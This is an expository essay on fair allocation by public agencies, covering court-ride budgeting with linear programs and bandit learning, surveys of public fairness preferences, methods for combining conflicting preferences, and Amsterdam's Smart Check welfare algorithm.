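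This ranking can fail when the office has more than one kind of help to offer. In an example from the preprint, the office has $1 per client and can offer a $10 ride or a $1 transit voucher. One client in ten responds strongly to help, with a 10% chance of appearing without any, 30% with a voucher and 60% with a ride. For everyone else, the chances are 10%, 12% and 20%. Vouchers raise the chance of appearing more per dollar for both kinds of client. But if everyone gets a voucher, 13.8% appear, compared with 15% if the office spends the whole budget on rides for the responsive tenth. A linear program finds the better policy without a ranking.

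*Fairness vs Performance*, the 2026 paper that treats fairness as a goal in its own right, proves a more general result than earlier theorems, which covered only policies that fully satisfy a fairness criterion. It measures fairness by comparing how much each group benefits on average from the decisions, and the comparison can follow several principles, including equality and making the worst-off group as well off as possible. At every level of fairness, the best policies apply a cut-off to each group's probabilities of having the outcome. An analyst can therefore find the frontier by testing combinations of cut-offs and discarding the dominated ones. The theorem handles only one measure of fairness at a time, and its model has no budget limit.

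Some of these cut-offs are maximums, as when the bank had to reject its most reliable applicants to achieve predictive parity. The paper gives an example that could describe a medical treatment with severe side effects. Treating someone who has the disease is worth 1 to both the patient and the decision-maker. Treating someone who doesn't have it is worth −1 to the patient and −0.5 to the decision-maker. Patients therefore gain on average when their risk of having the disease is above 50%, while the decision-maker prefers to treat anyone whose risk is above 33%.

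In the paper's invented population, one group benefits more than the other. If the decision-maker wants a small gap, the best policy treats people in the better-off group only if their risk is below a maximum. Rejecting a patient with a 90% risk lowers the group's total benefit by 0.8, and the decision-maker loses 0.85. Rejecting a patient with a 60% risk lowers the group's total benefit by only 0.2, and the decision-maker loses 0.4. For a given reduction in the group's average benefit, the decision-maker therefore loses least by rejecting the patients who need the treatment most.

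This is levelling down, and it can happen even when a decision-maker weighs fairness against other goals instead of imposing a strict rule. The utility function of Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also allows it if the penalty applies to outcomes. An office that put a very large weight on equal appearance rates might do all it could for the group that misses court more often, then withhold useful rides from the other group to close the remaining gap. The penalty on spending does not cause this problem in the worked example, because money taken from one group can pay for rides in the other.

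### Learning what rides achieve

The example so far assumes that the office knows how much a ride helps each client, but an agency starting a new programme usually doesn't know this. It could run a trial that assigns rides at random, then use the results to choose a policy. But until the trial ended, it would keep giving rides to people who gain nothing from them, even after early results had shown that the rides don't help them.

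Chohlas-Wood and colleagues instead use a contextual bandit, a method that learns from each decision while trying to make good ones. The name comes from the "one-armed bandit", a slot machine, because a gambler facing several machines must also decide whether to play the one that has paid best so far or try another. The office first gives a few clients different kinds of help. It then repeats four steps for each new client:

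1. Use the results so far to estimate how each kind of help changes each type of client's chance of appearing.
2. Solve the linear program again with these estimates.
3. Treat the next client as the solution recommends.
4. Record whether the client appears.

If an office always followed its current best estimate and the first few clients with vouchers happened to miss court, it might never offer another voucher and never discover its mistake. The researchers compared three ways to keep exploring other options. The simplest, epsilon-greedy, follows the best estimate most of the time but occasionally acts at random. Thompson sampling draws one set of effects at random from those that fit the data and acts as if it were true. The third, upper confidence bound (UCB), uses an optimistic estimate of what each kind of help achieves. With the last two methods, the office is more likely to try an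 option it knows little about, and it stops once the evidence shows that the option is poor.

Penalizing unequal spending need not slow learning. The researchers calculated how many clients would be enough to find a nearly optimal policy when an agency collects data according to a fixed plan, and got the same number with and without the penalty. This is because the office already knows what it spends on each group and has to learn only the effects of the rides. The same reasoning would not apply directly to a penalty on unequal appearance rates, since the office would have to estimate those rates too.

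The required number of clients can still be very large. If every type of client might respond differently, it grows in proportion to the number of types times the number of actions. Halving the acceptable shortfall roughly quadruples it. An office needs far fewer clients if it assumes that the effects follow a simple formula based on a few characteristics, but then its policy depends on that formula being right.

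### The simulation

The researchers tested the method on simulated versions of Santa Clara's white and Vietnamese clients. In each of 2,000 runs, an office had $5,000 to spend on 1,000 clients and could offer each one a ride, a transit voucher or nothing. The office valued court appearances and had what the paper calls a mild preference for more equal spending.

The simulation used real client files, but the researchers changed how often clients appear in court to sharpen the conflict between the two goals. About 90% of the office's clients appear, according to the preprint, but in the simulation only about 51% would appear without help. Among Vietnamese clients, 71% would. Vietnamese clients, who tended to need more expensive rides, therefore also tended to gain less from them. For a client with a 50% chance of appearing, a ride would raise the chance to 98%. A voucher would raise it to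 85% for a client two miles from the courthouse, but only to 63% for one ten miles away.

Thompson sampling and UCB produced much better results for the 1,000 clients than random assignment did, and better policies for future clients. Epsilon-greedy also helped the clients but took longer to find a good policy. Random assignment could eventually find a nearly optimal policy, but people in the trial fared considerably worse in the meantime. Ending the random phase early reduced this harm but led to worse policies. The researchers also tried cheaper versions of random assignment, but none matched UCB's results for clients while spending less.

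The penalty reduced the gap in spending, but much of the gap remained. The office spent an average of $5 per client, and the average for Vietnamese clients was lower with every method.

| Learning method | Vietnamese clients, with the penalty | Vietnamese clients, without it |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | $2.79 | $1.64 |
| Thompson sampling | $3.79 | $2.81 |
| Epsilon-greedy | $3.71 | $2.62 |

The penalty raised spending on Vietnamese clients by about $1 in each case. A remaining gap is consistent with the office's preferences, because the office had only a mild preference for equality and rides for these clients achieved less per dollar. Spending on Vietnamese clients also differed by $1 between UCB and Thompson sampling, although the stated preferences were the same, so the choice of learning method affected the gap about as much as the penalty did.

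The simulation was also a favourable test because, according to the preprint, the office estimated the effects of rides and vouchers with a formula of the same form as the one that generated the simulated appearances. A real office would not know the right form in advance. It would also have to decide about other clients before learning whether earlier ones appeared, since it may offer a ride days or weeks before the hearing. The researchers suggest using an early sign, such as a client's confirmation that they will attend, until the outcome is known. This could introduce label bias if some groups confirm less reliably than others.

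### Evidence from real programmes

The assumption that rides get people to court has limited support. *Can transportation subsidies reduce failures to appear in criminal court?* (Brough, Freedman and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial with public defender clients in Seattle. Some received a transit card with $15 of credit or two to three months of free travel. Of the 265 people in the card group, 47% missed their first pretrial hearing, compared with 42% of the 203 without cards. The difference could easily be due to chance.

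The pandemic ended the trial after 468 of a planned 4,000 people, so the results can't rule out a reduction of up to 6 percentage points in missed pretrial hearings. Even on the most optimistic reading of the data, Brough and colleagues estimate that preventing one missed date costs at least $900, or at least $500 with the longer pass. In the worked example above, it costs $40 in the near group and $80 in the far group. A door-to-door ride might work better than a bus pass, particularly for someone who lives far from a bus route. But if many people miss court for reasons other than transport, an office that assumes every ride succeeds will overestimate what it gives up by spending equally.

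A trial of actual rides would provide better evidence. J-PAL's *Lowered Failure to Appear in Criminal Cases Through Free Rideshare Transportation* describes a proposed pilot at the courthouse serving Cambridge and Malden that would offer free rides to about 400 people and not to another 400. Its designers note that merely offering a ride may reduce missed medical appointments. If the same is true of courts, an office could improve attendance without paying for every ride it offers.

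Some places already provide rides. The Safety and Justice Challenge, an American initiative to reduce the use of jails, reports that the city attorney, the public defender and other local bodies in Hennepin County, Minnesota, worked with a company that arranges medical transport to set up a service called Court Ride. The public defender's office later took over the service and renamed it Client Ride. The initiative also reports that lawyers help clients schedule rides, and that the service has expanded to two suburban courthouses and to other appointments, such as meetings with attorneys.

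No agency appears to have used the method from *Learning to Be Fair* to decide who gets a ride. Several of the same researchers, including Chohlas-Wood and Coots, did run an experiment with the Santa Clara office that randomly assigned 5,709 clients to receive or not receive automated text reminders of their court dates. That experiment tested a different kind of help and did not use anyone's stated preferences about fairness.

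## What do people prefer when they are asked?

To compute a policy for providing rides to court, an office needs to know how many court appearances people would give up to make spending more equal. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues asked 297 Americans. On average, they preferred close to equal spending, which a parity rule would also have required.

### Three polls about court rides

The researchers recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The sample resembled the adult population in age, sex and ethnicity. Respondents read about the invented population described earlier, in which Black clients tend to live farther from the courthouse than white clients. They then saw a graphic showing five policy options from that population's Pareto frontier. Option B produced the most appearances, and option C spent equally on both groups. The researchers randomly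 showed some respondents the options in ascending order and the rest in descending order, because people can anchor on whatever they see first.

The vast majority of respondents would accept fewer court appearances to spend more on Black clients. Democrats and Republicans both preferred roughly equal spending on average, but people disagreed widely within each party, sex and racial group, so an office could not have guessed a person's answer from these labels.

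Two smaller polls asked what share of the rides, rather than of the money, should go to Black residents. The preprint of *Learning to Be Fair*, by Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, reports a poll of 136 people, and *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) reports one of 144. Rides were easier for respondents to understand, according to the preprint. In the poll of 136, the average answer in both parties was about half the rides, though Democrats more often wanted Black residents to have more than half. In the poll of 144, only 19% chose the option that minimised incarceration. The most common choice gave each race half the rides, and the average gave Black residents 55%.

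Splitting rides equally and splitting money equally are different policies when one group lives farther away. In the earlier example, with $10 and $20 rides and a $1,000 budget, an equal split of rides would give each group about 33 and spend two-thirds of the money on the distant group. An equal split of the money would give the distant group only 25 of the 75 rides. Yet the average respondent favoured an even split of the rides in one poll and an even split of the money in another. Different people answered the two polls, so this doesn't prove that the wording changed anyone's mind. But it is what one would expect if many people prefer a 50–50 split of whatever they are asked to divide.

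The layout may also have pushed people toward equal spending. If the five options ran in order of spending, as the ascending and descending versions imply, equal spending was always in the middle. People who are unsure often pick the middle of a scale, and reversing the order doesn't correct for this. Careless answers spread across the five options would also tend to average out near the middle. A survey that put equal spending near one end of the range would be a better test.

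### A rule or a large weight?

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues conclude from the spread of answers that fairness criteria risk producing policies that stakeholders don't want. The averages could support nearly the opposite conclusion, because an office that imposed equal spending without asking anyone would have come close to what the average respondent wanted.

The survey results don't distinguish between these readings. Someone who gives equality a large but limited weight will choose equal spending until it requires too great a sacrifice, while someone who follows a strict rule will choose it regardless. To tell them apart, a researcher has to increase the sacrifice and see who changes their answer.

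In the poll of 144, the imaginary programme produced at most 730 additional appearances, or 710 if half the vouchers went to Black residents. Equality therefore reduced the gain by less than 3%, and someone who accepts a loss of 20 appearances might refuse to lose 300.

The polls therefore support surveying people more than they support either theory of fairness. The average answer may match the criterion, but many respondents wanted something else, and the office would not have known how many without a survey.

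### Advertising food stamps

*Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation* (Koenecke, Giannella, Goel and a colleague, 2023) did vary the size of the trade-off, using a real programme, GetCalFresh. This website helps Californians apply for food stamps and finds many applicants through Google advertisements. In San Diego County, 23% of adults below the poverty line mainly speak Spanish, but only about 7% of the applicants who came through the advertisements did.

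The researchers ran English and Spanish advertisements in alternating four-hour blocks in autumn 2020, so that the campaigns would not bid against each other. The Spanish campaign cost 3.8 times as much per application under one of Google's bidding methods and 1.4 times as much under another. Under the first method, a daily budget spent entirely on the English campaign would bring in about 39 applicants, three of them Spanish speakers. The same money spent on the Spanish campaign would bring in 20 applicants, 13 of them Spanish speakers.

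The researchers then recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans, of whom 1,532 passed attention and comprehension checks. Each person answered one of five versions of the survey. In the two realistic versions, which 626 people answered, the stated cost of reaching one Spanish speaker equalled that of reaching three or six English speakers. Respondents compared six ways to divide the budget, two at a time, across all 15 possible pairs. The option a person picked most often counted as their favourite, and ties went to the option with fewer Spanish speakers. The researchers adjusted the results to match the make-up of the wider population.

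| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite option is the one with the most applicants, at 3 to 1 | 26% | 46% |
| The same, at 6 to 1 | 27% | 48% |
| Prefer the most applicants to a 23% share of Spanish speakers, at 3 to 1 | 31% | 49% |
| The same, at 6 to 1 | 37% | 58% |

Most Democrats, and probably about half of Republicans, would give up some applicants to reach more Spanish speakers. Each version of the survey included only about 150 Republicans, too few to establish whether a majority of them would. Doubling the stated price hardly changed how many people favoured the option with the most applicants. Among Democrats, the option closest to 23% won the most comparisons at both prices. This pattern could appear if people followed a parity rule or if they paid little attention to the numbers. The price made more difference when respondents chose only between the most applicants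 and a proportional share, which suggests that some were weighing one against the other.

A differently worded question in the same survey reversed the result. When respondents had to choose between helping one Spanish-speaking applicant and helping three or six English-speaking ones, majorities in both parties chose the larger group. Koenecke and colleagues argue that these answers are a poor guide to policy, because GetCalFresh has to divide a budget among many people, and a choice about a few applicants doesn't let respondents express a preference for balance. They also point out that someone who assigned one fixed value to helping each English speaker and another to helping each Spanish speaker would always want one of the extreme options, but many respondents preferred something in between.

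The two questions may also have described different trade-offs. By the paper's figures for the six-to-one version, moving the whole budget to the Spanish campaign gains 10 Spanish speakers and loses 29 English speakers, or about three lost for each one gained. In the question about individual applicants, the ratio was six to one.

Some respondents who seemed to care about efficiency may instead have favoured English speakers. In two of the other versions of the survey, where English speakers were more expensive to reach, Republicans were still the group most likely to want as many English speakers as possible, although most of them did not. Other biases, such as sympathy for the smaller group or a wish to please the researchers, could have favoured Spanish speakers. The survey was in English and did not seek out people who receive food stamps.

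The results may not carry over to other decisions either. 12% of the Republicans and 56% of the Democrats supported affirmative action at work, and far fewer wanted race to be a major factor in college admissions (2% and 16%). Respondents might have been more generous with an advertising budget because they were not competing for it.

After the study, GetCalFresh shifted its spending so that Spanish speakers would make up roughly the same share of its recruits as of people in poverty. It arrived at demographic parity after considering costs and public preferences, as the outcome-focused approach recommends.

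### Asking about the criteria themselves

Other researchers have asked people to judge algorithms instead of budgets. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) gave 100 online workers a scenario about predicting crime and another 100 a scenario about predicting skin cancer. Each question showed ten imaginary people, with their race, sex and true outcome, and two algorithms' predictions about them. The workers said which algorithm they thought was more discriminatory and explained why.

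The researchers wanted to find which of four criteria best matched each worker's answers: demographic parity, equal accuracy, equal false negative rates, or an equal share of wrong predictions among the people the algorithm flagged, which is equivalent to predictive parity. In simulations, identifying a person's criterion took at least 600 questions when they were chosen at random from the 9,262 possible ones. The researchers instead used a program that began by treating the four criteria as equally likely, updated their probabilities after each answer, and chose the next question to distinguish between the criteria that were still plausible. This reduced the number of questions to about 20.

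Demographic parity matched people's answers best in both criminal justice and medicine, even when the researchers explained the other criteria and worked out the figures for the participants. The researchers had predicted that most people would want equal error rates in criminal justice and equal accuracy in medicine.

This result doesn't show that people would support requiring equal screening rates for diabetes, a policy that leaves some patients in every group with worse decisions. The two algorithms in each question were equally accurate overall, so nobody had to accept more mistakes to get parity. The workers also judged only which algorithm was more discriminatory, and a person could call an algorithm discriminatory and still want their doctor to use it if it found more cancers.

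A different principle came out ahead in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (2018), a study of loan decisions by Saxena and colleagues. It compared three rules for treating individuals:

- Treat similar applicants similarly.
- Never favour a worse applicant over a better one.
- Make the chance of approval proportional to the chance that the applicant is the best choice.

Srivastava and colleagues report that people preferred the third rule, which the researchers consider similar in essence to calibration. Under that rule, groups with different prospects of repaying would get loans at different rates, so it conflicts with demographic parity. But people may apply one standard when they compare two applicants and another when they compare two groups.

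People's preferences also depend on what they know about the groups. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people to rate cancer-detection systems. In one question, a model trained only on patients of race A was 88% accurate, a model trained only on patients of race B was 78% accurate, and there was three times as much data for race A. Participants rated the fairness of three combined systems: one that was 88% accurate for both races, one that was 83% accurate for both, and one that was 88% accurate for race A and 78% accurate for race B.

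Participants rated equal accuracy as fairer when the separate models performed equally well, or when they had no figures for those models. When the models' performance differed, participants tended to rate the system that kept the difference as fairer. They often seem to have taken the difference as a sign that the task was harder for one group, which is close to the critics' argument about inframarginality.

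Outcomes alone would not justify that rating. A system that is 88% accurate for both races is better for race B than one that keeps the gap, and no worse for race A. Perhaps participants doubted that anyone could build it. The paper's account of the training data is also confusing. According to the abstract, people accepted gaps especially when they matched an imbalance in the data, but according to the introduction, they accepted such gaps less. The participants came largely from technical circles, through university mailing lists, graduate dormitories and LinkedIn groups about data science.

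People's views on whether an algorithm should be blinded to a trait also depend on the effects of using it. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of this research, describes a study that asked which inputs an algorithm may fairly use. Respondents found an input fairest when it made predictions more accurate, least fair when it widened disparities, and somewhere in between before they knew its effects.

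In all these studies, people judged algorithms as onlookers. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024) had a model make decisions about the participants themselves and let them try to improve their qualifications. In one experiment, neither the model's fairness between groups nor its bias against a participant's own group reliably changed how fair the participant thought it was. If that holds more widely, a fairness criterion could satisfy people who study a table of results without changing how fairly the people it protects feel they are treated.

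*Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects to testing criteria against public opinion because this approach assumes that people are good judges of what is fair. Srivastava and colleagues call their study purely descriptive, but they also make a moral claim when they argue that the most appropriate criterion is the one that reflects people's idea of fairness. *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* makes the weaker claim that public attitudes are useful material for a conversation between technologists and ethicists. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues likewise describe their poll as only one input into a policy decision.

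### From answers to a formula

An office must turn people's answers into weights for its utility function before it can use them. If it asks people to choose a point on the Pareto frontier, each answer gives a range of possible weights. In the earlier example with rides at three prices, a person who chose to close half the gap would reveal a weight between 0.25 and 0.75 appearances per dollar. A person who chose equal spending would reveal only a minimum weight.

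Paired comparisons can narrow the range for a person's weight. If someone would give up 5 of 25 appearances to close a $10 gap in spending, but would not give up 6.25, their weight is between 0.5 and 0.625. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest this method, which they trace to Christopher Jung and colleagues (2019), among others. They suggest it partly because people may not want to say openly how much racial parity is worth to them, and choosing between two realistic outcomes is a less direct way to answer.

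Real answers are rarely so consistent, so analysts usually treat each choice as partly random. If U(A) and U(B) are the values that a person places on two policies, a common formula is

Pr(person chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U(A) − U(B))).

Someone who values the policies equally chooses A half the time, and someone who values A 2 units more chooses it 88% of the time. The analyst looks for the weights that make the person's choices most likely. This method tolerates the occasional careless answer, but if the person cares about something that the formula for U leaves out, the analyst will attribute their choices to something else.

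The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 15 with six options to 190 with 20, which is more than most people would answer carefully. The analyst must then ask about only some of the pairs and rely on the formula for the rest.

WeBuildAI, a project on distributing food donations, builds a model of each participant's preferences. Each participant compares possible recipients of a donation, and the system uses these comparisons to infer how much that person cares about factors such as poverty and distance. When a new donation arrives, each participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings as votes to reach a decision. Srivastava and colleagues describe a similar proposal by Noothigattu and colleagues for moral dilemmas involving self-driving cars.

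People then don't have to vote on every donation, but there is a danger that their models will vote on cases unlike any they considered. If the comparisons leave out how much food a charity already has, a participant's model can't learn that the participant cares about it, and will ignore it for every donation.

People who compare individual recipients also have little chance to show whether they want balance between groups. Koenecke and colleagues see this limitation in earlier research on moral choices that affect only one or two people. That research includes *Who Gets What, According to Whom?* (Hannan, Chen and Joseph, 2021), an experimental study of what people consider fair in allocating services.

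None of these methods can detect support for an option that the survey leaves out. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues asked respondents only how to divide a fixed ride budget between Black and white clients. They acknowledge that discouraging judges from issuing warrants might be simpler than providing rides and keep more people out of jail. An agency with enough money to give everyone a ride might also have no reason to equalise spending.

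## Whose preferences should count, and when should they be overruled?

An office that surveys people about rides to court must first decide whom to ask. Its clients may want whatever keeps most of them out of jail. Taxpayers may care more about the cost, and crime victims about whether the case goes ahead. The officials who run the programme must consider their budget and the law. If these people disagree, the best policy depends on whose answers the office uses.

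### Clients, the public or officials

*Learning to Be Fair* leaves open whose preferences should count. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues propose that an agency start from the preferences of "stakeholders", but they surveyed a cross-section of American adults, few of whom are likely to be public defender clients. Their formal model uses a single policymaker's utility function. They say they adopt the preferences of a social planner, whereas research on fair division looks for ways to arbitrate between individuals who want different things. Someone must therefore settle any disagreement between stakeholders before their method can be applied. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues call identifying the relevant stakeholders a difficult problem with no general solution.

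There are reasons to count the preferences of clients, the public and officials. Clients live with the consequences, and they know whether people miss court for lack of transport or because they can't leave work. But clients who live near the courthouse gain from a policy that spends nothing on those who live far away. The public pays for the programme, though most people have never needed it. Officials are legally responsible for the decision, but they may prefer the option that is easiest to defend.

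The choice of sample also gives some people more influence than others. A survey that mirrors the adult population weights every adult equally, so public defender clients as a group have almost no influence on the result. The office could survey clients separately and publish both sets of answers to show how far they differ, but it would still have to choose between them.

### Combining answers that conflict

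Even within one group, the office needs a way to combine different answers. In the earlier example with rides at three prices, the best policy spends nothing on the far group if the weight on equal spending is below 0.25, and spends equally if it is above 0.75. Suppose three people have weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 3. Adding up their utilities is equivalent to using their average weight, 1.1, so the office would spend equally. In a majority vote, the far group would get nothing.

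Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If the third person's true weight were 0.9, an honest answer would produce an average of 0.4, and the far group would get only half as much as under equal spending. Claiming a weight of 3 would get that person the policy they wanted. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that a designer can remove this incentive by having people vote on each decision an algorithm faces. Only the direction of a person's preference then counts, so nobody gains by overstating its strength. The drawback is that the votes don't show how much each person stands to lose.

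That information can change the verdict. Suppose a policy makes each of 800 majority members better off by 1 unit and each of 200 minority members worse off by 3 units.

| Method | Result | Verdict | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up all gains and losses | 800 − 600 = +200 | Adopt | One person's gain can make up for another's loss |
| Majority vote | 800 to 200 | Adopt | The size of a gain or loss doesn't matter |
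| Average the two groups' averages | (1 − 3) / 2 = −1 | Reject | Groups deserve equal weight, whatever their size |
| Set a floor of zero for the minority | −3 is below 0 | Reject | No gain to others justifies a loss to the minority |

Adding up different people's gains and losses requires a common scale, which analysts can only approximate. A vote doesn't require one, but the policy would still pass if each minority member lost 30 units.

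Equal group weights make each minority member count four times as much as each majority member. If the minority were one person and the majority 999, that person would count 999 times as much. The result also depends on how the analyst draws the groups. If men and women each contained the same mix of winners and losers, both sexes would gain 0.2 on average. An analyst who grouped people by sex would then approve the policy, but would reject it after grouping them by majority and minority.

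A floor of zero would block the policy even if each minority member lost only 0.01. It also makes the present situation the standard for judging the policy. The minority in the example is not assumed to be disadvantaged, so a rich minority could use the same floor to block a tax.

When the gains are in money, compensation can sometimes resolve the conflict. If each majority member paid 0.75 units into a fund for the minority, the majority would still gain 0.25 each and the minority would lose nothing. All four methods would then allow the policy. This kind of transfer is not possible when the gain is an avoided jail term.

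### What a floor costs

Wojtowicz and colleagues work out what happens when a designer adds floors to an algorithm that makes many decisions on behalf of people who disagree. Let U_n be person n's welfare, w_n the weight that person receives, and b_n the lowest welfare the designer will accept for them. The designer's problem is to

maximise Σ w_n × U_n, subject to U_n ≥ b_n for every person.

They prove that the solution also maximises

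Σ (w_n + η_n) × U_n,

where η_n is an extra weight that is above zero only for people who would otherwise fall below their floor. In the example with 1,000 people, a floor of zero has the same effect as counting the minority's losses at least a third more heavily, since 600 × 4/3 = 800. With a floor of −1.5, the designer could apply the policy to half of the decisions. Majority members would then gain 0.5 each, minority members would lose 1.5 each, and the total gain would be 100.

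Raising the floors can never increase total welfare, and each further rise costs at least as much as the one before. The designer also has to choose what the floor means. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest several possibilities:

- Nobody is worse off than if the algorithm chose at random.
- Nobody loses more than a set fraction of the most they could have gained.
- The worst-off person does as well as possible.

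A designer can set similar floors for groups, but a group's average can be above its floor even when some members lose. If half the members of a minority gain 4 units each and the other half lose 3 each, the average gain is 0.5, which is above a floor of zero.

In a test on 2,387 people's choices between chatbot responses, three ways of combining the choices without floors, including one that added up welfare, all left some people worse off than random decisions would have. Floors prevented this, but average welfare fell further as the floors rose. Most of that loss came from protecting a small number of people. In data on kidney allocation and food donations, there was less conflict to resolve because people mostly agreed about the direction of their preferences and differed in how strongly they held them.

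The researchers estimated welfare in these tests from people's choices between options, so a welfare floor protects people from decisions they disagree with but doesn't guarantee a kidney to a patient who needs one. The results also depend on the assumption that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of the features in the data.

Someone still has to set the weights and the floors. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that this gives power to whoever sets them, and leave open who that should be. They point out that developers who train a chatbot on pooled ratings already set weights without saying so, because they choose who does the rating.

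### Preferences that seem unfit to count

Suppose 500 of the 800 majority members gain from the policy only because they dislike the minority. Without those gains, the total falls from +200 to −300. The economist John Harsanyi, who defended adding up people's utilities, argued in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) that the sum should leave out preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice. An analyst who follows this advice has to know people's motives, but answers to the food-stamp survey didn't show why some respondents favoured English speakers.

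In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a different distinction, between personal preferences about what people want for themselves and external preferences about what others should get. If a calculation counts external preferences, a person's share depends partly on how much other people like or respect them. Dworkin applied this to kind preferences as well as hostile ones. By that test, nearly every answer in the court-ride survey should be excluded, because most respondents were saying how an office should treat other people. He also doubted that governments could separate the two kinds in practice, and defended rights as a protection against the effects of counting external preferences.

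Survey designers can look for prejudice by changing which group is more expensive to help, or by calling the groups A and B. But neutral labels also hide any history of discrimination that might justify spending more on one group.

People may also answer without knowing the relevant facts. Harsanyi proposed counting the preferences people would have if they had all the facts and reasoned with great care. No one can observe those preferences, so officials who rely on them may substitute their own. The political scientist James Fishkin developed a more practical method, the deliberative poll. A random sample answers a survey, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then answers the survey again. This costs far more than an online poll, and the organisers' choice of briefing material can influence the answers.

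Deprivation can change what people want. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster compared people whose wants change this way to the fox in the fable that decides the grapes it can't reach are sour. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), the economist Amartya Sen cites a health survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows. Widows were among the most deprived people in that society, so Sen did not take their answers as evidence of good health. Similarly, clients who expect nothing from a public office might say they hardly need a ride, and an office that relied on their answers would spend its money on other clients.

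Sen proposed judging people's situation by what they can do and be, such as being well nourished or moving about freely. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum drew up a list of these capabilities in *Women and Human Development* (2000). An agency that uses such a list depends less on what deprived people say they want, but someone has to decide what goes on it. Officials could also dismiss any unwelcome answer as a product of deprivation. For example, a client might turn down a ride because of low expectations or because they already have a car.

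### Who chooses the options

In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that people exercise power by keeping issues off the agenda as well as by winning votes. The court-ride survey, for example, left out the option of discouraging judges from issuing arrest warrants. Respondents therefore couldn't choose to combine fewer warrants with text reminders, social services or rides, which the researchers suggest could make up for the increase in missed court dates that fewer warrants might cause.

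The narrower question has a practical defence. A public defender's office can buy rides, but it can't tell judges what to do, so asking about policies it has no power to adopt teaches it little about how to spend its money. But if every agency reasons this way, nobody asks the people affected about the warrants. The office could easily ask them an open question about what else would help. Their answers could show that it is working on the wrong problem, even though they wouldn't supply a weight for the utility function.

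Samantha Robertson and Niloufar Salehi make a related argument in *What If I Don't Like Any of the Choices?* (2020), using the example of algorithms that assign children to public schools from families' ranked lists. If a city has too few good schools, a better algorithm can only change which children get the places. They argue that concentrating on individual preferences may even hold back progress towards a fairer distribution. They still consider preferences a useful signal, but want people to have more expressive ways of taking part.

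Mona Sloane and her co-authors warn of "participation-washing" in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). People who label data or report errors take part in building a system, often without pay or recognition. Developers may also consult people briefly and then do what they had planned. The paper contrasts both practices with long-term partnerships in which participants share power over the design.

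Advocates of surveys can reply that an agency must divide this year's budget whether or not it has a partnership with its clients. If it asks nobody, officials will divide the money by their own preferences. An agency that runs a survey can also use other kinds of participation. Wojtowicz and colleagues add that people can contest weights and floors more easily once a designer has made them explicit. The few people with time for a long partnership may also not be typical, a problem that a random sample avoids.

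These replies are strongest when people disagree about how to run a programme. They don't cover what an agency should do when the people affected don't want the programme at all, as happened in Amsterdam.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model that would decide which welfare applications to investigate. Dutch investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of Amsterdam's investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer and More Efficient* (2025), the city mainly hoped to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much must repay the excess. City officials projected that the model would spare up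 to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

They knew how badly such projects could go. An algorithm had played a leading role in a scandal over childcare benefits, in which officials falsely accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. The Dutch government resigned over it in 2021. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* found that an algorithm in Rotterdam ranked welfare recipients partly by their clothing and their fluency in Dutch.

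Amsterdam gave its model and test results to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which worked with *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*. Their account, *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025, republished by the Pulitzer Center), describes a project that followed nearly all the usual advice on responsible AI. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and any earlier benefits. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, tried to avoid close substitutes such as postcodes, and chose a type of model whose scores people can trace back to particular facts.

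The training data were a weakness. The designers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, so it could learn any prejudice that had influenced them. The city also admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation. The technical analysis in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* shows that caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients, but more than half of the cases in the training data counted as worth investigating.

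### What the welfare recipients said

The city consulted its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved. It also consulted the Participation Council, a committee of 15 welfare recipients, advocates and others who spoke for the people the model would score. Officials presented the plan in autumn 2021 and returned for two more meetings. They then reduced the number of facts the model used, dropping some that might introduce bias, including age.

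The council was still opposed in March 2022, when it wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It called the algorithm disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed, since its members were too afraid of another scandal. A page on the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, nevertheless credits the council with "valuable input" on the algorithm's design and use.

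A utility function like the one Chohlas-Wood and colleagues propose could have used the council's views on which errors were worse. It could have represented the council's main objection only if having no algorithm was an option. The city treated the council's advice on design as useful but went ahead despite its advice to stop. Elected members of the city council also had little say. They learned of the pilot in March 2023, the month the city had planned to begin it.

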